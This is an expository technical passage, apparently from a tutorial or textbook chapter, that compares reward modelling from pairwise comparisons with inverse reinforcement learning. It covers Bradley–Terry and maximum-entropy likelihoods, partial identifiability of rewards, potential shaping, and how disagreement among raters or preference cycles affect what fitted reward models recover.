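The formula on the left is the maximum-entropy likelihood, with answers in place of routes. When $\alpha$ is 1, the formula on the right is the Bradley–Terry model. The formulas differ only in the set of options, and with two options the difficult sum has only two terms.

The same is true of the training step. With $\alpha = 1$, differentiating the logarithm of the general formula gives

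$$\nabla_\theta \log P(c) = \nabla_\theta r(c) - \sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} P(c')\,\nabla_\theta r(c').$$

A training step raises the reward of the option the person chose and lowers the rewards of all the options in proportion to the probability the model gave each one. For two answers, this reduces to the reward model's training step from the previous section. For a demonstration, the options are everything the person might have written, so the lowering part of the step is an average over all of them. Estimating that average means sampling answers from a policy that suits the current reward, and that policy changes each time the reward does. IRL from demonstrations can therefore involve a reinforcement learning problem inside every step of fitting the reward. Jeon and colleagues list several approximations that avoid computing the full average, such as reweighting a limited sample of trajectories.

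A comparison is simpler than a demonstration but usually gives less information about the reward. In Jeon and colleagues' illustration, a robot has to cross a room that has a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the choice may give evidence about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstrated path to the goal is also evidence against every path that stops short of it, so it is consistent with fewer reward functions.

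### Why the set of options matters

A demonstration is that informative only if the learner is right about which options the demonstrator had. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody observes these options, the learner may assume the wrong set, which can lead it to infer the wrong reward. Zeng and colleagues likewise consider the demonstration likelihood limited because it assumes complete knowledge of the available choices.

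The small example from earlier shows how badly this can go. The true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but human writers produce them 10%, 60% and 30% of the time. Suppose an IRL method reads these shares as free, Boltzmann-rational choices among all three answers, with $\alpha = 1$. B's lead over A is then the logarithm of the ratio of their shares:

$$r(B) - r(A) = \log\frac{0.60}{0.10} = \log 6 \approx 1.79.$$

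By the same calculation, C leads A by 1.10. The method ranks B best and A worst, so a wrong answer scores higher than the clear and correct one. Collecting more demonstrations wouldn't help, because the shares are already exact.

The mistake comes from assuming that every writer can choose among all three answers. Boltzmann-rational writers with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would produce A about 67% of the time if they could write all three. But most writers in the example can't write A. Suppose 15% can write any of the three and the other 85% can write only B or C. With the same rewards, they would produce A, B and C about 10%, 66% and 24% of the time, which is close to the shares in the example. An IRL method given information about which writers could produce A would get the order right, but the written answers don't show whether someone who wrote B disliked A or couldn't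 write it.

A comparison shows readers both A and B, and choosing A takes no more skill than choosing B. If the readers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model correctly gives A a reward 1 higher than B's. Developers know the set of options because they chose it. They still need to obtain A, either from one of the few writers who can produce it or from a language model, and readers must be able to recognise that A is better.

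### The case against the name

The example also supports keeping separate names for the two methods. IRL, as Russell and Ng defined it, learns from someone who performs the task, while a labeller only judges other attempts at it. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) treat IRL as a related but separate problem for this reason in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. The expert supplies the trajectories in IRL, whereas in preference-based reinforcement learning, their term for learning from comparisons, the algorithm usually generates them and the expert says which is better. Christiano and colleagues drew a similar contrast. They argued that because IRL needs demonstrations, it doesn't directly apply to behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very inhuman body.

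This difference affects what data developers have to collect, though Wirth and colleagues also describe how the two approaches are related. If we assume that a demonstrated trajectory is better than every alternative, a demonstration implies a large set of preferences. Methods for learning a reward from comparisons can then use demonstrations, and many IRL methods can be adapted to comparisons.

The more fundamental objection is that fitting a reward model to comparisons involves no planning. A driver who brakes before a bend doesn't brake for its own sake. To infer what the driver wants, a learner needs a model of the car and the road to predict what would have happened without braking. It also has to work out how a driver with each candidate reward would have behaved. Reinforcement learning turns a reward into behaviour, and "inverse" refers to running that process backwards. In a comparison,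 only the logistic function links reward to choice, and we can invert it by taking the logarithm of the odds, without knowing how the answers were written.

This objection is weaker for text than for driving. Choosing a token just appends it to the text, so inferring a reward from written answers doesn't require a learned model of the environment either. And if a whole answer counts as a single action, a demonstration is also a one-step choice, from an enormous set, with no later decisions to plan for. Planning matters only if each token counts as an action, since a writer may begin with a dull definition because a later paragraph depends on it. A method that inferred a separate reward for each token would have to account for this planning.

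Reward modelling and maximum-entropy IRL are both closely related to logistic regression, so this relation doesn't make reward modelling a different kind of inference from IRL. The maximum-entropy likelihood extends logistic regression from two options to many. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and actions have deterministic outcomes, fitting it is a convex problem, as in logistic regression. The computation is easier for comparisons because there are fewer options.

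Researchers use the term "IRL" inconsistently, so a reader can't tell from the label alone whether a method learned from actions or from judgements. Jeon and colleagues call the whole family of methods "reward learning" and say that IRL is the usual name for learning rewards from demonstrations. Wirth and colleagues call what a method learns from comparisons a utility function rather than a reward, partly because the estimate can drift if the expert's standards change. Sun and van der Schaar present the whole of language model alignment as IRL, yet their own table of problem settings lists IRL and preference-based reinforcement learning separately. Both rows have a learned reward model, but the IRL row has a dataset of behaviour and the other has preferences. The preference row includes RLHF and T-REX, a 2019 method that fits the Bradley–Terry model to ranked demonstrations, although its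 developers called it IRL. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, describes a Bradley–Terry objective as "contrastive IRL". That work learns from records of students and clinical care, and the objective uses recorded failures.

### Two kinds of discrete choice

Economists call this problem static discrete choice when a person chooses once and the decision doesn't affect later ones, as in McFadden's models of commuter travel. They call it dynamic discrete choice when today's decision changes the situation the person will face tomorrow.

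The classic dynamic example is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or replace it. Replacing an engine costs money now but reduces the cost of running the bus later. Rust wanted to infer how Zurcher weighed these costs from the records of his decisions. If $m$ is a bus's mileage and $a$ is the decision, a model of this kind gives each decision a value made of two parts:

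$$v(m,a) = u(m,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(m') \mid m, a], \qquad P(a \mid m) = \frac{e^{v(m,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{v(m,a')}}.$$

The immediate payoff $u$ serves as the reward. $V(m')$ is the value of facing next month's mileage $m'$ and deciding well from then on, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that discounts the future. The choice probabilities are logistic because the model adds Gumbel noise to each option, as in the derivation of Bradley–Terry. But $V$ depends on $u$, so testing each guess about the costs against the records requires solving the whole planning problem again. Maximum-entropy IRL does much the same. When outcomes are deterministic and there is no discounting, $V$ is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the subtotal that Ziebart and colleagues computed for each place on their map.

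Zurcher's case also shows that a small set of options isn't enough to turn IRL into reward modelling. Like a labeller comparing two responses, he had only two options each month. Suppose that at a certain mileage he replaced the engine half the time, so the two options had equal total value. If a new engine costs 8 units more up front than keeping the old one, he must have expected it to bring later savings worth 8 units. A static model fitted to the same choices would assign the two options equal immediate payoffs, leaving out the 8-unit difference in upfront cost.

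A labeller's choice fits the static model because it has no later consequences for the labeller and the answers are already finished. According to Rawat, the fields also differ in purpose. Economists who estimate such models want to recover people's preferences, with the best policy as a by-product, while engineers who use reinforcement learning usually want a policy that works. RLHF uses the economists' estimation method for the engineers' purpose, so its developers can tolerate errors in the reward that don't lead to worse answers. Arora and Doshi similarly recommend judging IRL by training a policy on the learned reward and measuring how much worse it does than the expert's policy under the true reward. This is hard to do for language models because nobody has the true reward.

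Russell's reasons for learning a reward function also apply only in part. A reward model for text is usually a language model with billions of parameters, so it isn't compact like a driver's 22 learned weights in the Pittsburgh study. His argument about transfer matters more, because the reward model has to score new answers to new prompts.

Fitting a reward model to comparisons is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in the broad sense of inferring a reward from human choices, given an assumption about how choices depend on reward. Its likelihood has the same form as in maximum-entropy IRL, but the set of options is the responses being compared instead of all possible trajectories. It isn't IRL in the narrower sense of recovering a reward from someone's actions by working backwards through their planning. Comparisons remove the difficult sum over all trajectories and the need to guess what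 a writer was able to write. They still require a correct model of how people choose, and they leave the ambiguity that Russell and Ng found, where different rewards explain the same behaviour.

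## How much of the reward could perfect choice data reveal?

Perfect data would usually reveal enough about a reward to find the best policy, even though other rewards would fit the data equally well. Suppose that people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and that developers can ask about every pair of answers as often as they like. The reward model then matches the true choice rates. If several rewards still fit, the ambiguity comes from the kind of data, and collecting more of it won't help. The reward is then partially identifiable, which means the data rule out some rewards but can't distinguish between the rest.

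### Rewards that fit the same data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much ambiguity different kinds of data leave about the reward in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that maps a reward $r$ to the unlimited data it would generate. For comparisons, $f(r)$ is the full list of choice rates. Rewards with the same $f(r)$ form a group, and even a learner with perfect data can only narrow the true reward down to its group.

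Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. Let $g(r)$ be the thing that developers want to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The data are good enough for that purpose if, for all rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$,

$$f(r_1) = f(r_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(r_1) = g(r_2).$$

In the small example, adding 5 to the scores of A, B and C changes neither the choice rates nor which answer is best. A developer who only wants the best answer can therefore ignore the ambiguity, but it matters when deciding whether C is good enough to show to anyone.

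### Moving reward between steps

When a task has several steps, a reward can also change in a less obvious way. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999, under the name potential shaping. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, with zero for finished states. Then add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward of each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards.

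Suppose an answer has two paragraphs, each with its own reward, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Suppose also that the state "has opened with a definition" has a potential of 2 and every other state has a potential of 0. The reward for the step into that state then rises by 2, and the reward for every step out of it falls by 2.

| Answer | Original rewards | Rewards after shaping | Total |
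|---|---|---|---|
| Definition, then a clear explanation | 0 + 3 | 2 + 1 | 3 |
| Definition, then a vague explanation | 0 + 1 | 2 − 1 | 1 |
| Joke, then a short explanation | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 2 |

The totals are the same, so people who compare finished answers make the same choices under both rewards. A writer who plans ahead also behaves the same way. Only someone who compares opening paragraphs without the rest of the answer would choose differently, because the joke wins by 1 under the original rewards and loses by 1 after shaping.

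The starting state's potential was 0 here. If it were $k$, every total would fall by $k$, which wouldn't change the order either.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues consider tasks with a finite number of states and actions. A trajectory runs from one of the task's starting states to the end, while a fragment can be any stretch of behaviour. This table gives their main results. It excludes steps that can never occur, since no data could reveal their rewards.

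| Unlimited data | What stays open | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | 3.2 |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy demonstrations | Potential shaping, and any change that keeps each action's average reward | 3.3 |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing | 3.8 |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping that shifts every total by the same amount | 3.9 |
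| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale; in some tasks, any change that keeps the order of single steps and which of them are worth zero | 3.10 |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least the scale, and everything left open by Theorem 3.9 | 3.11 |

Optimal demonstrations reveal the least about the reward. A driver who always takes the motorway may prefer it by a little or a lot. (Theorem 3.2 also assumes that the expert sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, as Russell and Ng found.)

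Demonstrators who make mistakes reveal more about the reward than those who always choose optimally. A Boltzmann-rational driver takes the worse road more often when it is only slightly worse, so the error rate measures how much the two roads differ. The maximum-causal-entropy model, a version of maximum-entropy IRL for tasks with uncertain outcomes, leaves the same ambiguity as the Boltzmann model. In both models the driver's choice depends on the immediate reward plus later reward, and potential shaping moves reward between the two without changing the driver's choice probabilities.

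For noisy comparisons of fragments, the proof is one line. Compare a single step with an empty fragment, which has a total reward of zero. If people choose the step with probability $p$, and $\alpha$ is the known reliability of their choices, the step's reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Theorem 3.8 gives an upper limit on how much of the reward choice data can reveal, because nobody can show a judge an empty clip. Christiano and colleagues compared clips of equal length, so their data cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step.

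These comparison results all assume that people judge a trajectory by its total reward. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that comparisons identify the reward better if people instead judge a trajectory by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available behaviour.

### Why mistakes are informative

Noisy judges reveal more about the rewards than perfect ones, because error-free choices show only the order of the answers, not the size of the gaps between their rewards. Suppose people never make mistakes, so everyone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. The true rewards could be 2, 1 and 0, but they could equally be 2, 1.9 and 0.

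With Bradley–Terry noise, the two cases produce different choice rates. If B is worth 1, people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C equally often. If B is worth 1.9, those rates are 52% and 87%.

The gaps matter when a policy can't give the best answer every time. For example, they determine whether a policy that gives A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time is better than one that always gives B.

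| True rewards of A, B and C | A 70%, C 30% | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The mixed policy is better under the first reward and worse under the second, and no number of noiseless comparisons between single answers could show which reward is right. Always giving A would beat both policies, but a model may be able to get an answer right only some of the time, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model also keeps the best policy from always giving A. With the writers' shares from the example (10%, 60% and 30%) as the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the best policy under the penalised objective gives B 61% of the time for the first reward and 79% for the second.

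Choices made without mistakes can still reveal the size of gaps in reward. In some tasks, they can do so because rewards add up. For example, if a judge is exactly indifferent between one overtake and two steps of cruising, an overtake is worth twice as much as a step of cruising. Judges could also choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C against B for certain. By Theorem 3.12, noiseless choices between gambles over full trajectories determine the reward except for its scale and the kind of shaping in Theorem 3.9.

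Without such extra information, the loss can be large. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) describe training as learning which of a pretrained model's existing skills to use for which prompt, when the model can't tell all prompts apart. They prove (Theorem 3.3) that for any such model and any training algorithm, there is some true reward for which the best achievable policy earns far more than the trained one, even with unlimited noiseless comparisons. The ratio between the two grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills. This worst-case result doesn't show that typical training goes this badly. The skills at risk do well across all prompts but often lose narrowly on any single one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that checking and correcting one's own reasoning is such a skill, because it lengthens an answer even when there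 is no mistake to find.

Noise in the choices removes this problem if developers know how the noise depends on the reward. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that when choices follow a known probability model based on reward, ordinary reinforcement learning methods that tolerate small errors in the reward can learn from those choices with few or no extra resources.

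But choices can reveal much less under a different noise model. Suppose people choose in proportion to the rewards themselves instead of their exponentials, so that an answer worth $u_1$ beats one worth $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. If the rewards are 0.9 and 0.3, people choose the better answer 75% of the time, and they do the same if the rewards are 0.09 and 0.03. The data reveal the ratio of the rewards, but not whether a prompt matters a lot or hardly at all. Zhao and colleagues show (Theorem 3.4) that training can again go badly wrong here.

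Developers also need to know that the noise is the same for every pair. A 73% preference for A over B could come from a gap of 1 and ordinary attention, or from a gap of 0.1 and judges who are ten times as attentive. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if each pair can have its own level of attention, any rewards in the right order fit the data. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would then be as hard to distinguish from 2, 1.9 and 0 as they were without noise. Mistakes reveal the size of the gaps only because of the model's assumption that a given gap always produces the same rate of mistakes.

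### Scores for different prompts

Theorem 3.9 leaves one constant undetermined for the whole task, because it covers comparisons between trajectories with different starting states. In language model data, the starting state is the prompt, and both answers in a comparison are normally to the same prompt. Each prompt therefore has its own undetermined constant. If one answer scores 3 and an answer to another prompt scores 1, the comparisons give no reason to think that the first is better. Scores for similar prompts may still be roughly comparable, because the same network is trained to produce them all.

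The missing constants don't affect reinforcement learning, because the policy has to answer whatever prompt it is given. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt adds 5 to every policy's average on that prompt and leaves the best policy unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that this also holds with the KL penalty. The constant also cancels in DPO's own loss. The constants do matter if a developer wants to withhold any answer that scores below some threshold, or compare average scores on medical and legal questions to see where the model is weaker. Comparisons within prompts don't reveal the constants, so they can't support either use.

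One remedy is to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows this, and argues that it can improve the labels because such answers tend to differ more in reward. With perfect data, a single pair of answers would be enough to link two prompts. But the labeller would have to decide whether a clear explanation of inflation is better than a correct translation of a menu, and it isn't obvious what that question means.

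The scale of the scores depends on the noise in people's judgement, so setting $\alpha = 1$ is a convention. A wrong overall scale does little harm in training, because doubling every score and doubling $\beta$ leaves the best policy the same, and developers tune $\beta$ anyway. But no single value of $\beta$ can correct for a scale that differs between prompts.

This can distort trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two comparisons in which nearly everyone agrees. In one, the losing answer has an obvious spelling mistake, and in the other it gives dangerous medical advice. Bradley–Terry assigns both pairs the same reward gap, although fixing the medical advice matters far more. If a model can improve on only one of the two prompts, the learned reward won't favour the medical one. Whitfill and Slocum prove (Theorem 4.1) that no algorithm can always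 find the best available model from within-prompt comparisons that record only which answer won.

Their alternative is to ask labellers how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five labellers. A model fitted to these amounts had 56% less squared error in predicting new ones than a model fitted to ordinary choices. Some of that advantage is expected, because the first model learned from the same kind of label that the test used. Still, the result suggests that people can report how much an improvement matters to them, and that their choices alone don't fully reveal this.

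### What demonstrations could reveal

Demonstrations have the opposite problem to within-prompt comparisons in one respect: they mix the immediate reward with the value of whatever comes next. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly which rewards fit a given policy. They assume that the demonstrator maximises reward plus the entropy of their choices. Taking the weight on entropy as 1, pick any value $v(s)$ for each state, and the reward

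$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s, a]$$

produces the policy $\pi$ (their Theorem 1). Counting gives the same result. A task with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers. That leaves 10 free, one for each state.

Choices in a second setting can supply the missing numbers. Cao and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that two policies that pursue the same reward determine it up to a single constant if their environments or discount rates differ enough. If Harold Zurcher had also run a fleet whose new engines wore out twice as fast, a new engine for that fleet would have cost the same but saved less money later. The difference between his decisions for the two fleets would therefore help to separate the price from the savings.

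Sometimes a single setting is enough. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks with a fixed number of steps. If each action has only one possible outcome and the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model, demonstrations determine the total reward of every trajectory, up to a constant. Working out the reward of each step then requires trajectories that combine the steps in enough different ways, just as the driving game needed some overtakes without the horn. For tasks in which every state can be reached from every other, Kim and colleagues prove that this works, given enough steps, exactly when the lengths of the possible loops have no common factor above 1. Being able to stay in one place is enough, because that is a loop of length 1, so they advise neuroscientists who want to infer what mice value in a maze to let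 the mice stand still.

Text has no loops, because every token makes it longer and no earlier state can recur. Potential shaping can therefore move reward between tokens freely, which leaves one undetermined number in the per-token reward for every unfinished answer. The usual practice of giving the whole score at the last token is one of many valid ways to divide the reward, and perfect data on complete answers couldn't show which one is true.

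In this ideal setting, demonstrations and comparisons of whole answers are equally informative. If Boltzmann-rational writers could write any of the three answers, the log ratios of the answers' shares would give reward gaps of 1, as the comparisons do. Both kinds of data leave one constant per prompt undetermined.

### Using the reward in a new setting

Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from some kinds of data may not apply once the environment changes, contrary to what Russell had hoped. The problem arises when the reward depends on what happens after an action as well as on the action itself.

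Suppose a driver who tries to overtake succeeds half the time, and an attempt is worth 1 on average. The driver's behaviour depends only on that average, so many different rewards for success and failure explain it equally well.

| Reward for success | Reward for failure | Average if half succeed | Average if 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 3.4 |
| −10 | 12 | 1 | −7.8 |

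On a quieter road where 90% of attempts succeed, these rewards lead to opposite choices. Theorem 4.2 shows more generally that if an action's outcome probabilities change in a new environment, even perfect demonstrations from the old one place no limit on the action's average value in the new one. For any value, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average value in the new environment.

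The theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, each row of the table must have the same reward for success and failure, and the problem disappears. A more limited form of potential shaping usually remains. Noisy comparisons of fragments also avoid the problem, because people can compare a successful attempt directly with a failed one.

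Theorem 4.2 mostly doesn't apply to plain text generation either, because the result of choosing a token is certain and is the same in training and in use. The theorem could apply to a model that searches the web or runs code if developers inferred its reward only from demonstrations, because what a search or a program will return is uncertain.

For a chatbot, the more common change is in the prompts. Skalse and colleagues note that when the reachable states in a new environment are very different from those in the training environment, the learned reward's values there depend mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies. Perfect comparisons on cookery questions do not constrain the scores for legal questions unless something about the network links the two. Zhao likewise describes inference in reward models generally as underdetermined beyond what the comparisons cover.

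## What is recovered when people do not choose as the model assumes?

When people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, fitting it recovers the scores whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones on the pairs that people compared. Those scores often rank the answers correctly. But the highest score can go to an answer that most people like less than another one, and the ranking can change if developers show the same people different pairs.

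### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of an assumed reward. For a given prompt, let $W(y_1 \succ y_2)$ be the share of records in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$. Scores that reproduce every choice rate exist exactly when each answer has a positive number $v(y)$ such that, for every compared pair,

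$$\frac{W(y_1 \succ y_2)}{W(y_2 \succ y_1)} = \frac{v(y_1)}{v(y_2)}.$$

The number $v$ is the strength in Bradley and Terry's original formula, and the score is its logarithm.

One way of collecting data guarantees that such scores exist. If the winning answer comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the losing answer comes independently from another distribution $p_-$, the score is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

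the log ratio of how often the answer appears as a winner and as a loser. Developers can arrange this by having a good model write all the winners and a poor one write all the losers.

In ordinary data a person picks the winner after seeing both answers, so winner and loser aren't independent and the log ratio is wrong. If people compare all three pairs equally often in the small example with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, A wins 73% of its comparisons with B and 88% with C. That gives A 1.61 wins and 0.39 losses, for a log ratio of 1.42. B wins as often as it loses, so its log ratio is 0. The log ratios therefore put A 1.42 above B, whereas fitting the model gives the correct gap of 1. Pukdee and colleagues also warn about data in which someone made the winner by editing the loser. The two answers then depend heavily on each other, and the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

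If no scores reproduce the choice rates, training still settles somewhere. For a pair with real choice rate $p$ and predicted rate $q$, the average loss is

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where $H(p)$ measures how evenly people split and doesn't depend on the scores. Training can only reduce the second term. Pukdee and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 adds this up over the whole data set: fitting minimises the average KL divergence from the real choice rates to the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. The weights make no difference if some set of scores fits every pair, because then every term can be zero. Otherwise a better fit on one pair costs accuracy on another, and the pairs that appear most often count for most.

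Collecting more data doesn't remove the error that arises when people don't choose as the model assumes. Pukdee and colleagues built artificial choice rates that no scores could reproduce, and worked out the closest Bradley–Terry model in advance. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the typical difference between the learned scores and that model's scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The predicted choice rates were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the choices followed a Bradley–Terry model.

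### Margin and connectivity

How accurately a finite data set ranks answers depends on the margin and the connectivity. The margin is the true difference in score between two answers. A large margin is hard to measure exactly, but a moderate error won't reverse the order of the two answers. Connectivity measures how well the collected comparisons link the answers that developers care about. It is low if two reward functions can differ a lot on those answers while predicting nearly the same choices on the collected pairs. For example, comparing only A with B and B with C, instead of all three pairs equally often, halves the connectivity, and never comparing C with anything reduces it to zero.

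Pukdee and colleagues tested both quantities on four public data sets. For each set, they trained a simple reward model on 10,000 of its comparisons, then tested the model on answers from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following data set.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
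| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, which are less informative about general instructions. SHP did better than both despite its smaller margins. But four data sets can't establish much about the relationship between margins and performance, and another reward model supplied the "correct" answers in the test.

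### When raters disagree

The model can fail when it pools people with different tastes, even if each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose raters are comparing three answers that differ in how bluntly they criticise a poem, and 51% rank them A, B, C while 49% rank them B, C, A. Then 51% prefer A to B, the same 51% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. If people compare all the pairs equally often, the fitted model gives B the highest score, 1.51, compared with 0.80 for A and 0 for C, even though a majority prefers A to each of the others.

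| Pair | Real choice rate for the first | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 51% | 33% |
| A and C | 51% | 69% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

Training settles where, for each answer, the differences between predicted and real win rates sum to zero. A's predicted rates must therefore add up to its real total of 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02, B's to 0.49 + 1 = 1.49, and C's to 0.49. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their total win rates. B comes first because it always beats C.

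Ranking candidates by their average success against the others is an 18th-century voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry scores give the same ranking whenever people compare random pairs and the reward model's input omits something that influences their choices. They call the missing information hidden context, which here is the rater's group.

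An answer's rank also depends on which answers it is compared with. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the theorem in which both answers in a comparison are drawn from the distribution that supplied the candidates, usually a language model. Each answer's rank then depends on its win rate against a random draw from that distribution. In the example, B comes first if C, which is nobody's favourite, makes up more than 2% of the draws, and A comes first if C makes up less. Adding near-copies of C can also change which answer wins, because ten paraphrases count as ten opponents.

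Developers can also change the winner by cleaning the data. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority votes they win and puts A first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities if only one person judges each pair.

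Whether A should win is debatable, because 49% of people rank it last and nobody ranks B last. The Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, which critics say rewards blandness. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a limit on how much worse the Borda winner can be than the best answer. If people choose noisily, the best answer's average value is at most a multiple of the Borda winner's. That multiple grows roughly as $\beta^2/4$ when $\beta$ is large, where $\beta$ here measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value, and it has no upper limit if their choices are noiseless.

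Choices between answers don't show how much each person cares, and this can matter more than the voting rule. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 each because the information slightly annoys them, while the other 20% gain 10 each. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 per user on average, but 80% of raters choose the answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data (Theorem 3.4). The order can be recovered if hidden context, such as a user's income, adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer (Theorem 3.2). The example doesn't meet that condition because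 opinions about the grant vary much more than opinions about other advice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of hidden context in real data. In HH-RLHF, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the reward model's input doesn't include which instruction applied. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons, and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

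| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpful pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

One remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. An answer that one group of raters liked and the other rejected gets a wide range. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4% in the better of two versions, which ranked 66.2% of helpful pairs correctly.

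These voting results assume that every answer can have its own score. A real reward model has to compute scores from features of the text, which can make its rankings worse. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda count at least never ranks C above B when everyone prefers B to C. Rawat reports that a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of features can rank C above B even then.

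### Preferences that go in circles

The majorities in the two-group example had a consistent order, but majorities can also form a cycle. If three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. The fitted model gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair instead of the actual two-to-one split.

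Such cycles become more likely as the number of answers grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of having no cycle shrinks exponentially if each rater's ranking is equally likely to be any possible order. Real raters agree far more than that, so the result is a poor guide to how common cycles are in practice, but it does show that they can arise even when every rater is consistent. Language models, which developers sometimes use as raters, may produce cycles in a similar way. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in one model's repeated choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings.

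### Judging a clip by its outcome or its decisions

A single rater can also depart from the model by judging something other than total reward. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge a clip of behaviour by the sum of the rewards in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubted this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the first.

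Their alternative is that people judge a clip by its regret, its shortfall from the best available behaviour. If $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that anyone could still collect from state $s$, and actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is

$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

The clip that approaches the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The chance of preferring a clip is the logistic function of the difference in regret, as in Bradley–Terry.

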